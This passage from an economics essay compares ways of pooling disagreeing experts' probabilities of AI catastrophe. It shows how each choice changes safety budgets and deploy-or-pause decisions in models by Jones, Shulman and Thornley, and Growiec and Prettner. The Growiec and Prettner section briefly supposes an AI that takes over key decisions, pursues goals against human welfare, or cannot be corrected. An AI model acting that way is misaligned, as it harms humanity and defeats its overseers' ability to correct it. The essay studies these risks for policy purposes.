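| Ambiguity-averse, k = 2 | $824 billion | 8.2% |
| Worst credible probability | $1 trillion | 10% |

The experts' reports don't determine k, and moving from k = 1 to k = 2 triples the acceptable cost. An analyst who adopts this rule to avoid arguing about the average therefore still has to justify a value of k.

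### Reporting each expert's verdict

David Keith's 1996 essay on climate change, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, argued that combining is rarely appropriate. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right, and an average can hide the disagreements that matter most for policy. Analysts can instead work out what each expert's judgement implies and report the results separately.

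For the programme, the analyst would report the four net benefits worked out earlier, from a loss of $99 billion under the most sceptical expert to a gain of $900 billion under the most worried. The official can see that the decision depends on how seriously to take the expert at 10%, and can ask why that expert is so worried. If all four net benefits had been positive, nobody would have needed to choose an average.

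Keith's approach provides no rule for choosing when the verdicts differ. The official must still choose, and that choice can be translated into weights on the experts. For someone who maximises expected value and weights the other three experts equally, funding the programme means giving the worried expert at least 6.5% of the weight. Reporting the verdicts separately leaves that judgement to the official, who is accountable for it, instead of to the analyst's formula. But an official with no view on AI may simply count the verdicts, which would give the worried expert's $900 billion no more influence than the sceptic's $99 billion.

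### When the policy could make things worse

Ambiguity aversion can also count against safety measures. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an attempt to halt AI development raises the risk. Governments make the attempt after a warning event, and research funding disappears. A powerful system arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

Suppose the $100 billion programme might backfire, adding two percentage points to the risk instead of removing a tenth of it. If it did, it would lose $2.1 trillion whichever expert was right. Using the arithmetic mean, the programme is still worth funding if the chance of backfiring is below about 8%. With k = 2, the limit is about 21%, because that rule gives the most weight to reducing the large loss that the worried expert expects.

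The worst-case rule rejects the programme if backfiring is credible at all, because the worst expected loss is then $12.1 trillion with the programme and $10 trillion without it. The rule ignores how unlikely that loss is. Two officials who want to avoid the worst can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause, depending on whether they have thought of a way for it to fail. Under Keith's approach, the analyst would report eight results, four with backfiring and four without, and only one would be positive.

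### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

A defender of expected value can reply that the analyst should account for caution in the size of the loss, L, or in the weight given to each expert, and that adjusting the probability further counts it twice. If extinction is worse than a $100 trillion loss, the analyst should raise L. If the worried expert deserves more than a quarter of the weight, the analyst should raise that weight. Once both are set correctly, the analyst has no reason to treat 2.78% as if it were 8.2%.

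Supporters of ambiguity aversion can answer that they are responding to disagreement among the experts. If all four experts had said 2.78%, the rule with k = 2 would set the payment at $278 billion, the same as expected value. The extra $546 billion is due entirely to disagreement, and no single change to L would reproduce the rule's payments for both the divided panel and the unanimous one.

But that also makes the rule expensive for a government that faces many hazards. The government would pay about three times as much to prevent the same expected damage when experts disagree as when they agree. If its credences are about right, moving money from disputed hazards to ones experts agree on would prevent more damage overall.

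A second drawback is that ambiguity-averse people may pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. It is worth $50, so an official who uses the worst-case rule would buy it. Now an assistant who has seen the coin offers to say, for free, whether it matches the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, where heads matches "yes" and tails matches "no". Experts' probabilities of "yes" on that question run from 10% to 90%.

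If they match, the probability of heads equals the probability of "yes", which is between 10% and 90%. If they don't, it equals the probability of "no", which has the same range. Either way, the official now values the ticket at its worst case, $10, and refuses to buy it. An official who foresaw this would pay up to $10 not to hear the assistant. Someone who averaged the experts' probabilities to 50% would still value the ticket at $50 after either message.

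The official could avoid this by committing in advance to buy the ticket whatever the assistant reports. The commitment has to be binding, because after either message the official would want to break it. A safety agency with the same rule might avoid a study of AI risk for fear of what it would do with the results. An expected-value maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information. That is a strong reason for a government to decide by expected value and report the spread of opinion alongside it.

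### Official guidance in the United States and Britain

US agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A revised version took effect for proposed rules in March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Circular A-94 covers federal spending programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored its 1992 version.

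Neither Circular A-4 nor Circular A-94 has a rule for pooling the probabilities of experts who disagree. Under the 2003 text of A-4, agencies that can put probabilities on the outcomes must report ranges and central estimates, such as the mean and the median. If the science is too uncertain for that, they may present separate scenarios without probabilities, which is close to Keith's approach. Under the 1992 text of A-94, analysts who use a single estimate should use the expected value.

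Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) criticised the 2003 guidance as vague about catastrophes whose probabilities analysts can't quantify with confidence. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) notes that the revision of A-4 had also lowered discount rates. Its withdrawal therefore makes distant catastrophes count for less. A US rule on AI might not depend on such a calculation, though. Since January 2025, agencies have had to repeal ten rules for each new one and more than offset its cost. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test for new rules.

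UK government departments must follow *The Green Book* (updated 5 February 2026), which has no pooling rule either. Analysts should give a central estimate, defined as the most likely value, and a range. They may sometimes use an expected value instead, though the guidance warns that the probabilities are often subjective and hard to estimate. For an unlikely catastrophe, the choice between the most likely value and the expected value matters more than the choice of average, because the most likely loss is zero whether the risk is 0.32% or 2.78%. Under the guidance, analysts should also consider tail risks, such as a pandemic, in proportion to the decision, and should be aware that confidence intervals often miss them.

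The Green Book also requires *switching values* for the preferred option. A switching value is the value a key assumption would have to reach for the option to stop being good value for money. The 1% break-even probability is one, so an analyst can meet this requirement without pooling the experts' estimates. Ministers can then compare the 1% with those estimates and apply their own appetite for risk. Other parts of the guidance could affect the result more. Analysts count only benefits to UK residents, and the standard appraisal period for a regulation is ten years. Unless the Treasury agrees to a longer period, a risk estimate that runs to 2100 would be the wrong input, however it was pooled.

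## How much to spend on AI safety: what the pooled input does to the answer

In the examples so far, the programme had a fixed cost, so the choice of average could only affect whether a government funded it. A government planning its whole safety budget also has to decide how much to spend. The economist Charles Jones modelled that decision, and the four-expert panel (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%) can supply the model's catastrophe probability.

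### The value of a life and the last dollar

Jones starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which government agencies use to compare the benefits of safety measures with their costs. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers can find such amounts by asking people, or by looking at what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

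Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the American average of about $56,000 per year. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

In the model, AI may cause human extinction once, at the end of a ten-year period. During the period, society spends a share s of its GDP on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The risk that remains is:

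δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αs)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, which surveys don't normally measure. φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Over ten years, this makes α equal to 6.93.

The best budget satisfies the first-order condition:

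u′(c) = −δ′(s) × βV

The left side is the value of a little more consumption now. The right side is the fall in risk from spending it on safety instead, multiplied by the discounted value of the life that people would go on to have. If the right side is larger, society should spend more. Jones also writes the condition as:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life / annual consumption)

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With rough lower guesses of 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for the last term, s comes to about 1.8% of GDP.

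The full model gives much larger budgets. Jones assumes that halving a person's consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable, so sacrifices become more painful as the budget grows. With his baseline numbers, the condition reduces to:

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ₀ × (1 − s)²

The 423 is the product of 6.93, the removable half of the risk, and a value of life of 122 years' consumption. That last number is lower than 180 because the average person has only 30 of their 40 remaining years left after the decade, and because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. His results are:

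| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
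| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% |

Every row except the last includes only people alive today. The last adds one future generation, the same size as the present population.

In the book version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts that 1% at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

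### Ten years of costs

The baseline's recommended spending conflicts with a simple calculation. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person, more than three times as much. Yet the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP.

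The cause is a mismatch of units. When Jones works out how effective the money is, one unit of income is ten years' GDP, and a single year's GDP counts as a tenth of a unit. When he sets the value of life at 180, one unit is a single year's consumption. Measured in decades of consumption, a life is worth 18. Putting both on the same scale divides the 423 by ten, apart from a small adjustment for discounting within the decade:

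e^(6.93s) = 42.3 × δ₀ × (1 − s)²

After the correction, each published budget is the best one for a risk ten times as high. The best budget is zero at a risk of 1%, 8.3% of GDP at 5%, 15.8% at 10% and 23.2% at 20%. Jones's case for heavy spending can therefore hold only for someone who thinks the risk without mitigation is several per cent. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, though the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and set no deadline. Jones's claim that a 1% risk is enough doesn't hold under the baseline's assumptions about effectiveness.

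### Four experts, four budgets

Jones doesn't pool experts' estimates. The budgets below come from solving the two equations for the four-expert panel, treating its estimates as risks of extinction within ten years if nobody spends anything on mitigation:

| Input | Risk | Budget, Jones's equation | Budget, costs counted for all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.78% | 26.6% | 1.8% |
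| Median | 0.55% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Log-odds average | 0.32% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Average of the four experts' preferred budgets | – | 13.8% | 4.0% |

The arithmetic mean is 8.6 times the log-odds average, and using it in Jones's equation gives a budget 7.5 times as large. In the corrected equation, the choice of average determines whether to spend anything.

Both equations have a risk threshold below which the best budget is zero. When s is zero, the left side equals 1, so the first dollar is worth spending only if the right side is above 1. That requires a risk above 1/423, or 0.24%, in Jones's equation and above 2.4% in the corrected one. Below the threshold, even the first dollar, which is the most effective, buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. The log-odds average is just above Jones's threshold, which is why the budget it implies is so small.

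Well above the threshold, the budget grows much more slowly than the risk. Taking logarithms of Jones's equation shows why:

6.93s = ln(423 × δ₀) + 2 ln(1 − s)

The budget depends on the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk adds a similar amount to the budget. Raising the risk from 0.5% to 1% adds 7.5 percentage points of GDP, and raising it from 1% to 2% adds 7.4. The budget grows more slowly than the risk because each additional dollar removes less risk than the last, and each further cut in consumption hurts more.

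Once the budget is large, extra risk raises it less, so the choice of average also matters less. The weight on future people raises the 423 to about 1,550. The budget is then 40% of GDP with the arithmetic mean, 23% with the median and 18% with the log-odds average, so the highest is little more than twice the lowest.

If the four experts' estimates are rival hypotheses with equal weights, the best budget is the one for their arithmetic mean, 2.78%. The government is trying to maximise expected welfare, which is linear in δ₀ for any given budget. Spending a given share of GDP removes the same fraction of the risk whichever expert is right, so the expected benefit is proportional to the arithmetic mean. The government should therefore average the probabilities rather than their logarithms, even though the best budget follows the logarithm of the risk.

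Another procedure is to average the budgets that the four experts would each choose. Under Jones's equation, the two least worried experts would spend nothing, the third would spend 15.8% of GDP and the most worried would spend 39.5%. The average is 13.8%, which a single planner would choose at a risk of 0.83%. If 2.78% is the right credence, that budget gives up about a sixth of the available net gain, while the 3.5% budget from log-odds pooling gives up more than two thirds.

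Averaging the experts' budgets can also give too high a figure. When costs are counted for all ten years, only the expert who puts the risk at 10% would spend anything, and that expert's budget of 15.8% raises the average to 4.0%. The best budget is 1.8%, because the money would be wasted under three of the four hypotheses. Its net gain is only about 1.6% of one year's consumption, so a government that used the median and spent nothing would lose little.

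### What the average of 10 million simulations means

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The length of the period and the effectiveness of spending also varied. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

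Each run finds the best budget for a planner who knows the risk, the removable share and everything else, so the 8.1% average is not advice to spend 8.1%. A government has to choose one budget before it knows which run matches its situation. It should choose the budget with the highest expected welfare across all the runs.

With Jones's ranges and equation, the best single budget is about 10.6% of GDP, roughly a third more than his average. A government that doesn't know the inputs can't avoid spending in the third of cases where it is useless, or spend more in the cases where it would help most. If costs are counted for the whole period, the best single budget is zero, even though some runs still call for spending. In those runs, some combination of a high risk, a large removable share and very effective spending makes the first dollar worthwhile, but the gains are too small to justify a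 budget that the government would also have to pay in all the other runs.

Jones also tried a wider range for the risk, from 0% to 10%. The average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with a budget of zero fell to 12.8%. This one assumption has a large effect, and disagreement about it is greater than either range reflects. Both simulations treat every value in the range as equally likely, so a risk below 0.1% comes up in only 5% of runs with the narrow range and 1% with the wide one. However, two of the panel's four experts put the risk at 0.1% or lower.

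### Risk, mitigability and effectiveness

In Jones's equation, the risk, the removable share and the value of life affect the budget only through their product. Halving the value of a life to $5 million therefore has the same effect as halving the risk, and either change gives a budget of 8.3%. Similarly, lowering the removable share from 50% to 5% has the same effect as lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1%, and either change brings the budget to zero.

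The removable share can't exceed 100%, which limits how much it can raise the budget. Raising it from the baseline can at most double the product, while switching from the log-odds average to the arithmetic mean multiplies the product by 8.6. Lowering the share can bring the product arbitrarily close to zero, and no survey used in these models measures the share.

Experts' estimates of the risk may also be linked to their estimates of how much of it can be removed. In an earlier example, the four experts expected a programme to remove 50%, 30%, 10% and 1% of the risk, and the most worried expert expected the smallest share to be removed. If those figures are the removable shares in Jones's equation, multiplying the average share by the average risk gives a budget of 18% of GDP. Multiplying each expert's share by the same expert's risk estimate and then averaging gives a budget of zero.

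A smaller optimal budget can reflect either pessimism or optimism about how effective safety spending is. If spending a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of the baseline 50%, the best budget falls to 7.2% because the money achieves less. If it removes 80%, the best budget also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk. The remaining risk in that case is 0.57%, compared with 0.67% in the baseline.

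There is little evidence for any of these effectiveness figures. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared Jones's rough calculation with the full model in his discussion of the paper. On his slides, the rough calculation uses a 1% risk and an η of 0.01 and gives spending of about $1,000 per person, while the model's baseline gives about 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Most of the gap comes from η, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum, more than 27 times the value in the rough calculation.

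Jones's function also assumes that extra money always lowers the risk. A commenter on the online post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* doubted this, noting that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. The commenter would worry if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year, a sum that Jones, in his slides, puts at a third of 1% of GDP and calls straightforward to justify. If some of the money could increase the risk, an analyst would need to subtract the expected harm before looking for the best budget, but Jones's equation has no term for that harm.

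### Criticisms of the inputs

Lashkari praised the paper for tackling an important question with little data, but questioned each part of the framework. During the pandemic, Covid was clearly killing people and the costs of fighting it were well defined. AI risk is more speculative, and it is less clear what the investment would consist of. Climate change may be a closer comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it. Jones's budgets are far from current practice, but this comparison doesn't establish which of the two is mistaken.

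He also asked about catastrophes that kill no one, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Analysts can't price these using the value of a statistical life. If an analyst takes the probability from a survey question covering both extinction and disempowerment and multiplies it by the value of everyone's life, they count permanent AI rule as if it killed everyone.

Lashkari listed several biases that could affect the probabilities in the 2023 survey. One is probability compression, people's tendency to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. If researchers who believe the risk is 0.1% tend to say 1%, the log-odds average will be much too high. Those overstatements will barely affect the arithmetic mean, which depends mainly on the highest answers. If compression lowers those answers, the mean may be too low. He also quoted critics who said the survey's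 questions reflected the concerns of people already worried about existential risk.

Lashkari also points out that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, although most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If a safety measure slows AI down, its cost includes the delay in AI's benefits, which doesn't appear in a safety budget. Lashkari would also let the government adjust its spending as it learns, instead of setting it once for the whole period.

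The value of life can be challenged as too high or too low. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the usual figure reflects what people will pay to prevent extinction. For comparison, she estimates that US programmes costing about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid devastating the country by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million Americans, this implies about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

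At that value, Jones's equation gives a budget of zero for a 1% risk. If the costs also count for all ten years, the threshold rises to about 24%, which is higher than even the most worried expert's estimate on the panel. But Chevalier doesn't claim that a life should be worth $0.75 million. People may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and countries may hope that others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that people care little about extinction.

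Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason to place a higher value on avoiding extinction. When one person dies, others survive and can have children, but nobody survives extinction. People may therefore accept a risk to their own life that humanity should not accept for everyone at once. Adding up the values of individual lives, as Jones does, would then understate the loss from extinction.

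### A package whose benefits are linear

Shulman and Thornley ask a simpler question than Jones. They calculate whether a fixed package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would be worthwhile for the United States. They project that ten years of the package would cost less than $400 billion and lower the probability of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

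The calculation has four steps:

1. With up to 9 billion people alive, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
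4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion.

Even on these cautious assumptions, the package's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share, worth $517 billion, is enough by itself to cover the cost.

Each of these steps is linear, so the benefit is proportional to the risk reduction. The package breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points (0.1 × 400/646). With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, it breaks even at 0.025 points. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate than 0.1, which would make the benefits about eight times the costs under the cautious assumptions.

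The calculation uses the reduction in risk, not the probability of catastrophe, so no average of experts' probabilities enters it directly. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Someone who pools estimates of the total risk still has to judge what share of it the package would remove. Using published estimates for the three dangers, Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the package breaks even if it removes 3.3% of that risk. If the total were only 0.32%, the package would have to remove 19% of it to break even.

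AI accounts for very little of the cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. Taken alone, on the same cautious assumptions, that spending breaks even at a risk reduction of 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000. If the panel's estimates are for an AI catastrophe of this kind within the decade, the share of the risk that $10 billion would have to remove is:

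| Input | Risk | Share that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.78% | 0.06% |
| Median | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| Log-odds average | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| Most sceptical expert | 0.01% | 15% |

If the spending would remove 1% of the risk, it passes the cost-benefit test on all three averages, and only the two most sceptical experts would reject it.

Jones's baseline implies that $10 billion would remove far less of the risk. If spending a year's US GDP, about $31 trillion, removes only a quarter of the risk, then $10 billion spent at the start, where money is most effective, removes about 0.011% of it. The spending would then break even only at a catastrophe probability of about 14%, which is higher than every average of the panel's estimates. If it instead removed a tenth of the risk, it would break even at about 0.015%. The two assumptions about effectiveness differ by a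 factor of about 900, while the arithmetic mean and the log-odds average differ by a factor of less than nine. For a budget of this size, evidence about how much risk safety spending removes could therefore matter more to the decision than agreement on how to pool the experts' estimates.

### How to spend a fixed budget

The pooled probability matters less once a government has decided how much to give up for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between research on more capable AI, safety research and paying customers. A regulator wants more computing power for safety and has set a limit on how much service customers may lose. It can take the extra from customers or from capability research, but slowing that research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later.

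In the baseline, customers are the cheaper source if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once the research is finished. Below that threshold, capability research should contribute computing power too. The threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%, because changing the probability scales the danger that each source of computing power would remove but does not change how the sources compare.

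The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra service falls as customers get more of it. If the value falls more steeply than assumed, the threshold rises from 63.5% to 240%, which means capability research should always contribute. If it falls more gently, the threshold drops to 43%. The probability would matter again if the regulator had to choose the limit on lost services. Under Gan's limit, the best customer-funded plan tested lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and a 5% probability to 2.6%. The same loss of services therefore reduces the probability by 24 percentage points in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

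## Whether to deploy, pause or regulate AI: what the pooled input does to the answer

A government that slightly overestimates the risk will spend slightly too much on safety. A small change in the pooled probability can matter more when deciding whether or when to deploy a dangerous AI system, because it can change the answer from yes to no. In several published models, however, the choice of average doesn't change the answer, which depends much more on how people value consumption, how many deaths AI would prevent, or how fast a pause would lower the risk.

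### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, imagines an AI that society can run for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces an annual extinction hazard δ. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Society chooses T to maximise:

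expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c. Death counts as zero. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to the value of each year of life, and it costs δ × u(c) in lost lives. Society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today, dividing $250,000 for a year of life by annual consumption of about $40,000. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, society should start only if the hazard is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

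How long to continue depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. Jones tries hazards of 1% and 2% a year, and admits that both are "completely made up". At 1%, the best plans are:

| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
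|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At 2%, society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

Jones doesn't combine the two hazards. If they are equally likely, their arithmetic mean is 1.5%, which is low enough to start, and at γ = 1 the best plan runs for 6.7 years. It is more accurate to average the survival probabilities e^(−δT) for each T, as with the institution that might fail in any year. That gives 7.5 years, so averaging the hazards instead makes little difference here.

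It can do a great deal of harm when the estimates are further apart. Suppose the four-expert panel's figures (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%) are annual hazards while the AI runs:

| Input | Hazard | Years of AI, γ = 1 | Years of AI, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.78% | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0.55% | 122 | 10 |
| Log-odds average | 0.32% | 249 | 15 |
| Average of the survival probabilities | – | about 9,900 | 0 |

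With γ = 2, using the mean hazard gives the right answer. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, which isn't enough to offset a one-in-four chance that the hazard is 10%. Using the median or the log-odds average would instead favor running the AI for a decade or more.

With γ = 1, the mean hazard gives the wrong answer. Short runs are worse than none, as the mean implies, but any run longer than about 25 years is better than none. By then, nearly all the expected loss from the worried expert's scenario has already occurred, while welfare in the safe scenarios keeps rising without limit. The best plan is to continue until even the most sceptical expert would want to stop, which has a 91% chance of ending in extinction. Few people would accept that plan. Averaging survival is the correct way to combine rival hypotheses, so the fault lies in the assumption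 that welfare has no ceiling.

### A single gamble

Jones's second model offers one choice, to deploy AI permanently or never. Deployment carries a one-off risk of extinction. If it succeeds, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite at once, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity. AI might also halve the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Society should deploy if the risk is below these break-even probabilities:

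| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the panel's estimates are for this one-off risk, the choice of average matters in only two of the nine cases, those with γ = 3 and without longer lives. In these two cases, the arithmetic mean of 2.78% is too high for deployment, while the median and the log-odds average are low enough. In the other seven, all three averages are low enough for deployment.

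With estimates from real groups, the choice of average can change the answer more often. The estimates from the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, have an arithmetic mean of 10.1% and a log-odds average of 1.7%. These two averages fall on opposite sides of all four thresholds for γ = 2 and γ = 3 without longer lives. The 2023 survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% fall on opposite sides of only the threshold for infinite consumption at γ = 2, though that survey also counted disempowerment.

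In the spending model, raising the risk from 1.8% to 2% would raise the budget a little. Here, at γ = 3, the same increase reverses the decision. But the wrong decision doesn't always lose much value. If the right credence is 2.78% and the threshold is 1.9%, a government that deploys because it used the log-odds average loses about 0.9% of the value of a successful AI future. That is a large loss in absolute terms, but it approaches zero as the right credence approaches the threshold.

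Longer lives raise the thresholds so much because their value is measured in the same units as the loss from extinction. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving deaths lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. This makes a constant yearly benefit worth a third more, and a society that cared only about this gain would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction to get it. Extra consumption raises the thresholds less because the welfare it can add is capped.

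Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI only increases consumption, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the threshold for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to about 91% for both values of γ. Part of this rise comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births and no discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. Estimating AI's medical benefits therefore deserves more of an analyst's time than refining the pooled probability.

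Lashkari points out that γ determines how quickly the value of life rises with income, which economists can measure. When income rises by 1%, the value of a life rises by roughly 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. In Jones's model, values that low can justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing even at γ = 1 and prefers higher values, as much of the economic literature does. Preferring higher values seems reasonable, because studies of people at today's incomes are weak evidence of how much anyone would value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

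### Why two models have such different thresholds

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and conclude that society should accept almost no risk of extinction. They compare a world where growth continues at 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the most important decisions. The takeover leads to either immediate extinction or 30% annual growth under an AI that serves human interests. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner should allow the takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

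All three of the panel's averages exceed that threshold, although the log-odds average of 0.32% only just does. Metaculus's figure for AI also exceeds it. Growiec and Prettner put that figure at about 3 percentage points of a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. At γ = 1 the threshold is 45%, and every average falls below it. At γ = 2 the threshold is about 0.001%, and even the most sceptical panellist's estimate is too high to justify deployment.

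These thresholds move so violently because of an assumption about the value of life. The model sets the value of a year to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be $1 a year. When γ is above 1, this makes a year of life enormously valuable compared with extra consumption. Recalculating the thresholds with Jones's value of six years' consumption gives:

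| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published threshold | Threshold if a year is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Jones's figure of six comes from the value of a statistical life, so the last column is better supported if the planner adds up the values of individual lives. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of the deaths could defend a lower threshold, but would have to argue for it directly. Deployment is justified at all of the panel's averages under the last column, but at none of them under the published column when γ is 1.5 or 2.

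The paper also raises a problem for anyone who compares survey answers with such a threshold. Growiec and Prettner break the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ the chance that an AI that starts with good goals can't be corrected when they later go wrong. One of their illustrations sets p₁ at 20% and the other three at 10%, which matches the superforecasters' overall estimate of 0.38%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a low overall estimate can include a much higher risk once AI has taken over. In this scenario that risk is 19%, fifty times the overall estimate.

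A planner deciding whether to allow a takeover needs the 19% figure. No method of averaging can recover it from forecasts that are low because forecasters expect nobody to take the dangerous step.

The planner accepts a higher risk of extinction when it would come later. In the baseline, the planner would allow a takeover that is certain to end in extinction if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With a 0.003% risk at the start, the planner would also accept a 1.2% chance of extinction after 50 years from an AI that can't be corrected. Survey questions about extinction by 2100 don't separate immediate from delayed catastrophes, so an analyst can't easily match the answers to either threshold.

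Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society should pay if it can't stop AI but can buy complete safety. With γ = 1 and the other inputs at baseline, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The same formula gives 44% for the panel's arithmetic mean, 11% for its median and 6.5% for its log-odds average. The choice of average changes the payment greatly, but at γ = 1 it doesn't change whether the planner would allow the takeover.

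### How fast a pause lowers the risk

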